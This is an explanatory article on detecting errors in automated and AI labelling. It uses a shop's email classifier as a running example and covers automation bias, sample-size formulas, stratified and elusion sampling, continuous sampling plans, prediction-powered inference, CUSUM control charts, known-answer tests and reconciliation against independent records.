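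Hiding an AI's advice when the AI is uncertain can reduce some errors and increase others. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judging cases where the AI's advice was wrong made correct treatment decisions 62% of the time without the AI, 50% with it, and 55% when the system withheld uncertain advice. But withholding advice also led them to miss more patients who needed treatment. A reviewer at the shop might likewise give too much meaning to a missing label.

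The choice of reviewer mattered more than pay in Beck's experiment. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was too small. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures people saw were all correct or all wrong. This makes it less clear that the radiologists in the mammogram experiment trusted the AI because its first ten suggestions were correct.

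The effort of correcting an error can matter too. When people had to type the right number after marking one as wrong, they marked fewer as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy barely changed. If the shop's reviewers can approve a label with one click but need five to change it, they will probably approve more wrong labels. A simple "this looks wrong" button would avoid that.

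Many products show the AI's reasons to help people judge its answers. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, such explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. For the shop's emails, the explanation "The customer asks to cancel" would be true and convincing even though the label is wrong.

### Appeals find errors late

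An organisation that makes formal decisions usually has another group of checkers, the people who hear appeals. They look closely at individual cases and have a reason to doubt the original decision. But they see only the cases somebody objects to, often long after the decision.

An appeal could hardly have uncovered the survivor benefits problem. The audit covered only decisions to grant benefits, and a survivor who receives money by mistake has no reason to challenge the decision. Survivors who want to appeal usually have one year, as Lostritto explains. The inspectors warned that incomplete letters may make it harder for survivors to understand or appeal a decision.

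Another part of the department shows the value and limits of appeals. By law, VA must make a reasonable effort to help veterans gather evidence for their claims. If it fails to obtain a medical record or arrange a necessary examination, VA calls this a duty-to-assist error. According to VA's website, staff may find such an error when a veteran appeals to the Board of Veterans' Appeals or requests a higher-level review, in which a more senior employee looks at the case again. VA then gathers the missing evidence and decides that veteran's claim again.

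In December 2021, the department introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that collects medical records, searches them for keywords and writes a summary. It also assesses whether a claim is ready for a decision or needs another examination. A human employee then decides the claim, using the summary as a reference. If the tool misses a record, the employee may never know the record exists.

Hogan (2026) investigated the tool for The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*. According to the version KSL published, the department recorded just over 66,000 evidence-gathering errors in fiscal 2021, before the tool's launch, and more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026. The share of decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back for more evidence and reconsideration rose from about 23% to 35%. The department counts these errors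 only when a veteran appeals, and many never do, so the real number could be much higher.

The department says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, attributes the increase to the number of denials that veterans took to higher-level review, which quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. This could account for much of the increase, since four times as many reviews at the same error rate would turn 66,000 errors into about 264,000. But more reviews would not by themselves raise the share that reviewers send back, and Slaven did not address that figure when The Beam asked about it.

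Critics of the tool have some direct evidence. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's records. The department had denied that veteran's asthma claim without arranging an examination. Employees in three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed important details. An earlier audit, *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), found that automated summaries of blood pressure readings also left out relevant information, and that staff still had to search all the evidence by hand.

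These examples show that automated summaries can be wrong, but not how much of the overall rise such errors caused. The published figures don't separate automated errors from human ones, and the tool handles only certain medical conditions. Veterans may also have changed which decisions they appeal. Another department official, Margarita Devlin, told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was close to 94%, its highest in two years. That figure comes from a sample of both approvals and denials, so it could improve even while reviewers send back a larger share of the cases that veterans contest. To measure the tool's effect, the department would have to compare similar claims that staff decided with and without it.

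## How many items must people check, and which ones?

The shop can't afford to have a person check all 500 daily emails. It can instead use a sample check, in which a person reads a chosen set of emails and compares each one with the model step's output. At the 48 seconds per item that Beck and colleagues measured, checking 25 emails a day takes 20 minutes. Depending on which emails the person picks, the check could reveal the duplicate-order fault almost at once or never.

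### How many checks it takes to meet an error

Suppose a share p of the emails is wrong and the checker picks emails at random. Each pick is right with probability 1 − p, so n picks are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case, the sample contains at least one error:

**chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

At the shop's error rate of 2%, a sample of five emails has a 10% chance of including a wrong one, and a sample of 25 has a 40% chance. Even among samples of 50, 36% would contain no error, although one email in 50 is wrong on average.

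Solving for n gives the number of checks needed for a chosen chance C, where ln is the natural logarithm:

**n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)**

Manufacturers often use this formula to set sample sizes. In an example from Jose (2023), checking 59 items without finding a failure gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of all items are good. The table applies the formula to the shop, with C at 95%.

| Wrong emails per day, out of 500 | Error rate | Checks needed |
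| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10% | 29 |
| 25 | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 2% | 149 |
| 5 | 1% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1,497 |

The size of the inbox doesn't appear in the formula. A company with 50,000 emails a day and the same error rate also needs 149 checks, so a policy of checking 1% of everything would give it 500 a day and the shop only five. (The formula slightly overstates the number when the sample is a large part of the whole. If the shop drew all its checks from a single day's 500 emails, 129 would be enough.)

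The same reasoning shows how high the error rate could still be when n checks find no errors. The highest plausible rate, p, is the one at which the chance of finding no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The error rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

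*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a complication. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* For the shop, 149 checks without an error are still compatible with ten wrongly closed accounts a day. After a month of 25 checks a day, 750 checks without an error are still compatible with two a day.

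The rule also covers only the period the sample came from. If the fault on the website starts on Friday, checks from Monday to Thursday cannot detect it.

### How long the fault goes unnoticed

A company usually cares more about how many customers a fault affects before anyone finds it than about sample size. If each day's checks have a chance d of including a wrong email, finding one takes 1/d days on average. The last column in the table shows how long the shop would have to keep checking to have a 95% chance of finding one.

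| Daily checks | Average delay | Accounts wrongly closed by then | 95% sure by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 at random | 10.4 days | 104 | day 30 |
| 5 at random, by a checker who recognises 70% of errors | 14.7 days | 147 | day 43 |
| 25 at random | 2.5 days | 25 | day 6 |
| 5, one from each label | 4 days | 40 | day 11 |

Bad luck can make the delay much longer than average. With five random checks a day, about one fault in 20 would last more than a month, and the shop would close about 300 accounts.

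The second row assumes a checker who sometimes accepts a wrong label. An error is then found only if the checker picks the email and recognises the mistake, which lowers the effective rate from 2% to 1.4%. This also weakens the rule of three, so 149 clean checks by this person would put the error rate below 2.9% rather than 2%. If all the checkers share the model's misreading, they will not find the fault however many emails they check.

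### Check every label

A checker who reads five emails a day finds the fault in four days on average, instead of ten, by taking one email from each label. This is a stratified sample, which is drawn separately from each group of items. The ten misread emails make up 2% of the inbox but a quarter of the 40 emails under account cancellation, so the one check there has a 25% chance of finding a misread email.

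Stratifying can also slow detection. If the model had put the ten emails under a label that receives 200 a day, one daily check there would take 20 days on average to find the fault. The shop receives an average of 100 emails per label, so one check per label finds a fault sooner than random sampling does in labels smaller than that, and later in larger ones. The tradeoff is often worthwhile, because errors in small labels are otherwise easy to miss.

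Statistics Canada found an extreme case in its Labour Force Survey, which uses software to assign occupation codes to people's descriptions of their jobs. When a new list of occupations split some old ones into several, the agency had distributed many past records among the new codes at random, in realistic proportions. A school crossing guard could therefore be coded as a security guard. The software later learned from these records.

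Evans and Wile (2025) report in *Life in the fastText Lane* that this model was right about 74% of the time overall, but 0% of the time on two small occupations, which had 38 and 28 records in a six-month test set. They reassigned the old records based on each record's wording and trained a new model, which scored 84% and 75% on those occupations. Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, so anyone tracking only that figure would hardly have noticed the fault or the repair.

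A stratified sample makes overall accuracy slightly harder to calculate. If the shop checked equal numbers from each label and averaged the results, it would get 95%, because account cancellation would count for a fifth of the inbox. The shop has to weight each label by its real share, as the inspectors did in their audit of survivor benefits, which brings the figure back to 98%.

### Check what the automation throws away

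Wrongly discarded emails lead to very few complaints, so sampling the discarded emails is especially useful. Lawyers have a standard method for this, called an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, software sorts through millions of documents to find the relevant ones, and nobody reads most of the rest. The test checks a random sample of the documents the software rejected. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains that the share of relevant documents in the sample gives an estimate of how many the software missed. The test has become popular partly because relevant documents are often so rare that a random sample of the whole collection would contain hardly any.

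Suppose the shop adds a marketing label and deletes the 100 emails a day that the model gives that label, ten of which come from real customers. At the rate of complaints assumed earlier, the shop would delete emails from 100 customers before the first one followed up. Checking five random deleted emails a day would find the problem in 2.4 days on average, after the shop had deleted about 24 customers' emails. But the shop has to keep deleted emails long enough for someone to read them, so in n8n it can't use the default of dropping unmatched emails.

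A low error rate in the discard pile can be misleading if the pile is large. If the software discards 100,000 documents and an elusion test shows that 1% of them are relevant, it has missed about 1,000 relevant documents. If it found another 1,000, its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is only about 50%.

Even that figure may be too high, because some of the 1,000 documents the software kept may be irrelevant. If only 600 are relevant, recall is 600 out of 1,600, or 38%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already marked as relevant or irrelevant.

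### Check the costly actions more often

Wrongly closing an account does more harm than sending a general enquiry to the wrong team, so the shop should check more of the emails under account cancellation, even before it suspects a fault. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault like this one within two days, it would need to check 75 random emails a day from the whole inbox, but only six a day from account cancellation.

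Some checks must still cover the other labels and any discarded emails, so a reasonable split of 25 daily checks might be ten for account cancellation and 15 for the rest. The ten would have a 96% chance of finding the duplicate-order fault on its first day.

### Why checking only low-confidence emails fails

Many systems send people only the items with low confidence scores. Insee, France's national statistics office, does a version of this when it assigns an activity code to each newly registered business. Its old software returned no code when a description didn't match any of its examples, so a person had to handle the case. The machine-learning model that replaced that software in November 2022 always gives an answer, according to Insee's *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2026), and people still check answers that may not be good enough.

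This is a sensible use of people's time, but, like a confidence threshold, it misses any error that comes with a high score. Statistics Canada's figures show how many confident answers can be wrong. Its Retail Commodity Survey estimates how much Canadians spend on different kinds of products. One large retailer sends over 10 million rows of sales records every week, and a model assigns each product description one of about 140 codes. The model is of a simpler kind than a language model but does much the same job as the shop's.

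Every four weeks, the agency draws a sample of 1,000 product descriptions, and staff code them by hand. It first removes duplicates, so that staff don't spend time on the same text twice. It then divides the descriptions into four groups, according to whether the product existed when the agency built the model and whether the confidence score is at least 0.9. Within each group, it sorts the products by code and sales before taking the sample, so the important codes are sure to appear. Laroche and Tremblay, in *Assessing the Quality of a Coding Process*, give the average results of eight such samples:

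| Group | Correct, by product | Correct, by value of sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products the model had seen before | 84% | 93% |
| New products | 80% | 85% |
| Confidence of 0.9 or more | 87% | 95% |
| Confidence below 0.9 | 63% | 75% |
| All products | 84% | 93% |

The low-confidence group deserves attention because more than a third of its codes are wrong. But it contains only about 10,000 of the more than 100,000 descriptions, so it has roughly 3,700 errors, while the rest have at least 11,700. If staff corrected every low-confidence answer and checked nothing else, they would miss about three-quarters of the errors.

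Here too, overall accuracy hid very poor agreement on some codes. In the most recent sample, Laroche and Tremblay scored each code on a scale where 1 means complete agreement with staff and 0 means agreement no better than chance. About half of the codes scored 0.95 or more, but 18 of 71 scored below 0.5, and four of those scored below zero.

Raising the confidence threshold does not solve this. In *Need for Speed*, Evans and Oyarzun (2021) tested an earlier model for the Labour Force Survey on a year of past records. When they accepted every industry code with a confidence of at least 0.88, 95% of the accepted codes were right, but accuracy was much lower in many industries. To "avoid systematic error", they required 95% accuracy in each industry. This raised the threshold to 0.96 and cut the share of records the model could code from 62% to 41%. The shop could apply the same rule by letting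 the automation act only on labels that have passed their own test. It would have to repeat the test regularly, because the account cancellation label would have passed easily before the website fault.

### Check new kinds of items

New products were somewhat harder for the retail model than familiar ones, and a completely new kind of item can be harder still. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has employers describe workplace injuries in their own words, and a model turns the descriptions into codes for details such as the worker's occupation and the part of the body affected. By 2019, the model assigned about 85% of all codes. Its training data contained no Covid-19 cases, so for 2020 the Bureau had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona". After the Bureau added those cases to the training data, the model's share of codes rose to about 92%.

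A change in the labels also makes familiar items new to the model. In 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to a revised classification of injuries. According to its *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, the share of nature-of-injury codes assigned by the model fell from 95% to 72% that year, while its share of occupation codes, which the revision did not cover, rose from 83% to 89%. The revision probably caused the fall, although the agency doesn't give a reason.

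The Covid rule worked because everyone knew about Covid. When the shop launches a product or changes its delivery company, it could likewise send every email that mentions the change to a person for the first few weeks. But nobody had announced the website fault, and "please cancel the second one" contains no unusual word that a rule could look for. Regular random checks are meant to catch faults like this. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a presentation by an economist at the agency, recommends several precautions against unexpected events, which include holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the model.

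### When to check more, and when less

The right number of checks changes over time. The Labour Force Survey sets it from each human coder's error rate the month before, so coders who make fewer errors get fewer checks. Evans and Oyarzun proposed treating the model like another coder, with people checking a random 50% of its codes at first and 10% in the long run. They expected the overall error rate to fall from 14.8% to 9.5%, mainly because staff could use the time saved to check the harder records that people still coded. The model went into use in October 2021.

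A monthly adjustment would be slow for the shop. In 1943, the quality engineer H. F. Dodge published a plan for factory production lines that adjusts after every error. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the procedure, known as CSP-1:

1. Check every item until a chosen number in a row, i, are correct.
2. From then on, check only a fraction, f, of the items.
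3. As soon as one of these checks finds an error, return to step 1.

The US military adopted the plan for its own inspections, and SQC Online's *Military Standard 1235C* still offers a calculator for the 1988 version.

Suppose the shop sets f to one in 20, or 25 emails a day. Staff read these emails before the automation acts on them, so they can prevent any error they find. When the duplicate orders begin, it takes 50 checks on average to meet a wrong email, which is two days. (This is slightly less than the 2.5 days above, because the checker now reads emails as they arrive rather than at the end of the day.) Staff then check everything until they have seen i correct emails in a row. If nobody repairs the fault, the results in the long run depend heavily on i:

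| Correct emails in a row before checks are reduced | Average length of full checking | Average checks per day | Wrongly closed accounts per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 87 emails | 63 | 8.7 |
| 200 | 2,793 emails, or 5.6 days | 375 | 2.5 |

Waiting for 50 correct emails in a row before returning to sampling is almost useless here. When 2% of emails are wrong, any 50 in a row have a 36% chance of all being right, so staff soon return to sampling while the fault continues. By the rule of three, 50 correct emails show only that the error rate is below about 6%. A run of 200 works much better but takes a great deal of reading. The shop should treat full checking as a temporary measure while somebody looks for other emails like the one that was wrong.

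For any choice of i and f, Dodge's plan guarantees a limit on the average share of errors that get through in the long run, whatever the error rate. With i at 200 and f at one in 20, this limit is about 0.8%. But Dodge assumed that the process was in statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others.

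Shared errors violate both parts of that assumption. The shop's error rate jumps from zero to 2% overnight, and the errors all affect one kind of email. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, but a higher one. In the worst case, errors arrive only while staff are sampling. An average of 19 wrong items then get through before staff catch the 20th, and the next 200 items, which staff check in full, are all correct. The result is 19 uncaught errors in 220 items, or 8.6%, more than ten times the original limit.

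The shop's ten emails a day are too few to come close to this. An automation that works through folders of similar documents could come closer, because a whole folder of misread documents might arrive just after staff had reduced their checks. Mixing documents from different folders before processing them would help.

### Combining a few checks with thousands of model labels

Sample checks can also correct the statistics that a company takes from the model's labels, such as the inflated count of departing customers on the shop's monthly chart. If the shop used only the emails that staff had checked, its estimate would be free of this bias but imprecise. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines the two sources:

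**estimate = average of the model's labels on unchecked items − average of (model's label − person's label) on checked items**

The first part uses many labels that may be wrong. The second part uses the few items whose right answer is known to measure how wrong the labels are on average, and removes that error from the estimate.

Suppose the shop receives 10,500 emails in three weeks, and staff check 500 of them at random. Among the 10,000 unchecked emails, the model labels 800, or 8%, as account cancellations. Among the 500 checked emails, it labels 40 that way, but staff find that only 30 customers want to leave. The model's count is therefore too high by 10 in 500, or two percentage points. Subtracting this from 8% gives an estimate that 6% of customers want to leave, which is the true figure in this example.

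Staff labels alone would also give 6% here (30 out of 500), but with a wider margin of error. With n checked items and N unchecked ones, the 95% margin for the combined estimate is:

**1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N)**

For the shop, the margin of error is ±1.3 percentage points, compared with ±2.1 using the staff labels alone. The margin is smaller because the model is right most of the time, so its errors vary much less than the labels do. Without the model's labels, staff would have to check about 1,200 emails to reach the same precision.

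A later version adds a number, λ (lambda), that controls how heavily the estimate relies on the model. At 0, the estimate uses only the staff labels, and at 1 it is the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model's labels are biased. The best λ for the shop is about 0.7, which reduces the margin to ±1.1 points.

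*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning: when unchecked items far outnumber checked ones, prediction-powered inference reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the square of the correlation between the model's labels and the correct ones. With an R² of 0.5, a company needs about half as many labels. In the shop's example, R² is 0.73, so the shop could need nearly three-quarters fewer.

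A poor model may not reduce the number of items people must check. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that with few human labels, the model's labels improve the estimate only if they correlate well enough with the truth. Its rule of thumb for one version of the method implies a minimum correlation of about 0.35 with 20 human labels and 0.14 with 100. The shop's model has a correlation of 0.86, well above both minimums.

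### What the correction needs

The method works only if staff choose the emails at random, or at least with known probabilities that the calculation accounts for. If they checked only low-confidence emails and the ten daily errors all had high confidence scores, the correction would be zero, and the estimate would stay at 8%.

When the items people check are chosen at random, the method can work even if the errors are shared. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method on AI judges, which are models that grade other models' work. In one test, all the judges failed on the same 8% or so of the items. In another, their errors had a correlation of about 0.82. The estimates stayed valid in both because their validity depends on the random human checks. Less accurate judges only make the estimates less precise.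 When people checked between 5% and 15% of the items, the method also needed fewer human labels than the alternatives in the study.

Another approach is to measure the model's error rates once and use them to correct later counts. This would fail at the shop because the model made no errors before the website fault, so the shop would have concluded that its counts needed no correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which compares the two approaches, names error rates that vary with the kind of item as an important subject for further research.

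*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns the method into an alarm. Each day, it combines a few human labels with many model labels to estimate the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when the low end of that estimate exceeds the normal error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. An ordinary margin of error is meant for a single look at the data, so someone who checks daily will eventually get a false alarm by chance. The paper uses wider margins that keep the chance of ever getting a false alarm below a fixed limit. In its tests, which included a language model, the alarm detected problems sooner than one that used human labels alone.

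Averaging errors since the start would make the shop's alarm slow. Suppose the automation runs without errors for 90 days before duplicate orders push its error rate to 2%, and the shop tolerates an increase of one percentage point. Even if staff check every email, the average doesn't reach 1% until 90 days later, when the automation has wrongly closed 900 accounts. Restarting the average every month would help, though each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. The shop could also run a separate alarm for each label, since a quarter of the account cancellations are wrong from the first day of the fault.

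All these methods treat the human label as correct, but people often disagree about difficult items. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) reports that two experts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics who code the same injury description agree only about 70% of the time. Two people can also agree on a wrong label. *Integrating Machine Learning into Coding of the 2021 Canadian Census Using fastText* (Stelmack, 2021) describes a small study in which a more experienced person reviewed answers that two coders had agreed on and accepted only about 70% of them. The coders had received the same training, often worked near each other and asked each other for advice, so they were likely to make the same mistakes.

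The Bureau of Labor Statistics dealt with this by having a panel of experts recode 1,000 cases, then comparing both the model's and the staff's codes with the panel's. Measure reports that the model matched the panel's occupation code in 74% of cases and the ordinary coding process in 68%. A panel is too expensive for daily use, but the shop could have two experienced representatives settle the right labels for a few hundred past emails, without seeing each other's answers or the model's. It could then use those emails to test how many errors its regular checkers recognise.

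## What can be monitored automatically between checks?

Sample checks take staff time every day, and a shop that reads 25 emails a day still leaves 475 unread. Software can track other signals continuously at almost no cost. Most of these signals, such as how often the model uses each label or how often staff reopen a closed account, tend to change when labels go wrong, but they don't directly show whether a label is right.

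### Counting the labels

The duplicate orders raise the number of emails labeled as account cancellations from 30 a day to 40. Earlier calculations treated the 30 as fixed, but the real count varies from day to day. If customers decide to leave independently of one another, the variance of the daily count equals its average, so the standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5. The shop might easily get 25 or 36 cancellations on an ordinary day.

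A control chart, introduced for factories by the statistician Walter Shewhart in the 1920s, plots a count or rate over time with limits that mark unusual changes. The upper limit is usually three standard deviations above the average, which for this label is 30 + 3 × 5.5, or about 46. A count of 40 is well below that, so during the fault the chart has only about a 12% chance of signaling on any given day. It takes eight days on average to signal, and by then the shop has wrongly closed 84 accounts.

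The weakness of this chart, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, is that it judges each day alone and ignores recent history. One day with 40 cancellations is unremarkable, but six in a row are not. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from day to day:

**today's total = yesterday's total + today's count − 35, or 0 if that is negative**

The 35 is the usual 30 plus an allowance of 5, half the rise the shop wants to detect. Because of the allowance, the total tends to fall on ordinary days. The reset to zero keeps quiet weeks from pushing the total below zero, which would hide a later rise. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold, here 27.

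| Day | Cancellations | Count minus 35 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two days before the fault | 37 | +2 | 2 |
| One day before | 31 | −4 | 0 |
| Fault, day 1 | 42 | +7 | 7 |
| Day 2 | 38 | +3 | 10 |
| Day 3 | 44 | +9 | 19 |
| Day 4 | 35 | 0 | 19 |
| Day 5 | 41 | +6 | 25 |
| Day 6 | 40 | +5 | 30 (alarm) |

None of these counts reaches 46, so the ordinary control chart would never have signaled an alarm. The CUSUM also roughly dates the start of the problem to the day after the total was last at zero. A formula in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* estimates the new daily level. Here, dividing the final total by the six days it took to build up and adding 35 gives 40.

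### Fast detection or few false alarms

A lower threshold finds the fault sooner but goes off more often for no reason. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average time between false alarms, with the allowance k and the threshold h both measured in standard deviations:

**days between false alarms ≈ (eˣ − x − 1) / 2k², where x = 2k(h + 1.166)**

For the shop, k is 5/5.5 = 0.91 and h is 27/5.5 = 4.9, so x is about 11 and the result is roughly 38,000 days, or a century. The same formula gives the delay during a fault if k is first reduced by the size of the rise, here 10/5.5 = 1.82.

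| Chart | Average delay | Accounts wrongly closed by then | Average time between false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-sigma limit | 8.4 days | 84 | 2 years |
| CUSUM, threshold 27 | 6.1 days | 61 | About a century |
| CUSUM, threshold 15 | 3.7 days | 37 | 2 years |
| CUSUM, threshold 10 | 2.7 days | 27 | 4 months |

With a threshold of 15, the CUSUM has about as many false alarms as the three-sigma chart and finds the fault in less than half the time. That is probably a better choice for the shop than 27, because checking a false alarm takes only a few minutes of reading emails. A threshold of 10 is harder to recommend, because if the shop ran equally sensitive charts for all five labels, it would get a false alarm about every four weeks.

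The CUSUM detects small rises much sooner than the three-sigma chart but is slightly slower to detect large ones. In the textbook chapter's comparison, the three-sigma chart takes 44 days to detect a rise of one standard deviation in the average, while the CUSUM takes 10. For a rise of three standard deviations, the three-sigma chart takes 2.0 days and the CUSUM 2.6. Many companies therefore run both.

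Daily counts in real inboxes are slightly skewed towards high values, so false alarms are more frequent than the formula predicts, though at a threshold of 27 they would still be decades apart. A bigger problem is that busy days tend to follow busy days. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 days gave one every 38 when the correlation between one day and the next was 0.5. The usual remedy is to forecast each day's count from the previous days and the season, then chart the difference between the forecast and the actual count.

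### What a chart of labels misses

A shift in a model's outputs is visible without knowing the right answers, but it doesn't by itself establish that accuracy has fallen. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 research papers, tool websites and other sources, makes this point about all such measurements. For example, a price rise that drives away ten more customers a day would produce exactly the same chart as the duplicate orders. The alarm is a reason to read ten emails under that label, which would nearly always show whether the model is misreading them.

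Small faults hardly show in the counts. If the model wrongly closed one account a day instead of ten, the CUSUM with a threshold of 27 would take about 18 years on average to go off. The shop could tune a chart to a rise of one a day, but if it accepted one false alarm every two years, that chart would still take about 110 days to detect the fault. The counts also stay level when errors offset each other. If the model filed ten billing emails under account cancellation and ten cancellations under billing, both labels would keep their usual totals.

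### Emails with known answers

A known-answer item is a test item whose correct label is known in advance, so software can compare the automation's label with the correct one without a person rereading the item. The shop can write or collect a few hundred such emails and send them through the automation regularly.

A random selection of 200 past emails would mostly contain ordinary ones, so a model that misread a rare kind could still score 98%. It is better to list the kinds of email first, including the rare and awkward ones, and write about five differently worded examples of each. Some should contain words that point to the wrong label, such as "cancel my order but keep my account open". An email that appears as an example in the model's instruction is useless as a test, because the instruction already gives the correct label.

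A model tends to read similar emails alike, so five examples of each kind can reveal a misreading that affects the whole group. Five would be far too few if errors were independent, because by the formula for sample checks, five right answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%.

The shop should run the full set after every change of model or instructions, before the new version handles real emails. The software should report results for each kind of email, because the total score can rise even when a change introduces a repeated error. Suppose the set has 200 emails, five each of 40 kinds. The old model gets 190 right and the new one gets 192, but the new one misreads all five emails of a kind that the old model always read correctly. Customers who send that kind of email will now get the wrong result every time.

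Model upgrades cause this sort of problem in practice. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents and found that newer models can break an agent's workflow because its instructions and tests fit the old model's behaviour, so some teams keep older models running alongside the new ones.

The shop also needs to test on a regular schedule, because a provider can change a model without notice. Running all 200 emails every night would add 40% to the number of emails the model reads. Running one email of each kind, or 40 a night, would add 8%. Suzuki's tests showed that a model can label the same text differently from one run to the next, so an email that fails once is worth rerunning before anybody investigates.

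A thorough test sends the emails through the whole automation, including the steps after the model. This requires made-up customers whose accounts the automation can safely close. The shop also has to leave the test emails out of its label counts, or 40 extra emails a night will distort the charts.

A serious weakness of known-answer items is that somebody has to think of them, so the shop's first set would have contained no duplicate orders. After the fault, the shop should add several and keep them permanently, so that a later change to the instruction can't bring the error back unnoticed. Pan and colleagues found that teams in fields as different as human resources and computer infrastructure used the same method. They start with a set of questions and correct answers, collect real interactions with users, and have experts review additions to the set. This can be slow, and some teams in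 regulated fields without public data spent months collecting and labelling examples.

### Comparing labels with independent facts

Reconciliation means comparing two separately made records of the same thing, as an accountant compares a company's books with its bank statements. The shop can compare the model's reading of an email with the business's other records on the customer.

For instance, people who want to close their account rarely have a parcel on the way. Suppose only three of the 30 customers who choose to leave each day have one, but so do all ten customers with a duplicate order whose accounts are closed by mistake. The number of closed accounts with an undelivered order then rises from three a day to 13. Ten errors were hard to see among 30 ordinary cancellations, but a count that is usually three varies less, with a standard deviation of √3, or 1.7. A three-sigma limit is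 therefore about eight, so even the simple control chart raises an alarm on the first day of the fault.

Customers' later behaviour can also reveal a misreading. Somebody who tries to log in to a closed account, or opens a new one with the same address and places an order, probably never wanted to leave. These signs take longer to appear, but they also work for customers who had no parcel on the way.

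Reconciliation is especially useful for emails that the automation discards, because those lead to so few complaints. If the model files an email under marketing but the sender bought something last week, the software can set it aside for a person to check. An automation that reads invoices can compare each total with the purchase order. Checking the contract tool's output against the public database of contract values would have exposed the repeated $34 million before anybody used the tool's list.

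The second record has to be independent of the model. If the automation writes "asked to leave" in the customer's record and the check uses that same record, the two will always match. Some labels can't be compared with any other record. When the model wrongly sends a general enquiry to the delivery team, no order or payment shows the mistake, and the only trace of it may be that an employee forwards the email to a colleague.

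### Corrections, reopened accounts and complaints

Employees correct the automation's work by changing a label, moving an email to another team, reopening an account or reversing a refund. Each correction is a sign that a person disagreed with the result, and most business software already records these changes.

Such repairs are rare on ordinary days, so even a small increase stands out. Suppose staff normally reopen one account every five days. During the fault, one in five of the ten affected customers complains the same day, as in the earlier example, and staff reopen those accounts immediately. The average rises from 0.2 a day to 2.2. An alarm set at three reopened accounts in a day would go off after just under three days on average, with a false alarm about every two and a half years. This alarm is faster than the CUSUM with a threshold of 15, and the shop needs no special statistics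 to use it.

The shop should count reopened accounts in its customer database rather than emails the model labels as complaints, because the model may misread those emails too. It also has to consider how many results people look at, because representatives who are too busy to check labels will correct fewer of them, and the falling correction rate will look like an improvement. Dividing corrections by the number of items people opened gives a fairer figure.

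Asking customers directly is of limited help. A participant in workshops that Rao and colleagues held for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy ones to answer. In some kinds of work, feedback also comes very late. Pan and colleagues describe AI insurance agents whose mistakes become apparent only through real consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

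### Detecting emails unlike earlier ones

The signals so far depend on what the model or the staff did with an email. Software can also monitor the emails themselves and raise an alarm when recent ones differ from earlier ones. It can turn each email into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far this week's emails are from last month's without anyone having to label them.

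Such a test would probably miss the duplicate orders if the shop ran it over the whole inbox, because they make up only 2% of the emails and resemble ordinary cancellations. It is more likely to catch them if the shop runs it separately for each label, because a quarter of the emails under account cancellation are now about a second kettle. A list of the phrases that have become more common since last month might also have "second one" near the top. But according to Naveed and colleagues, methods that look for problems within particular groups get less attention than overall measurements.

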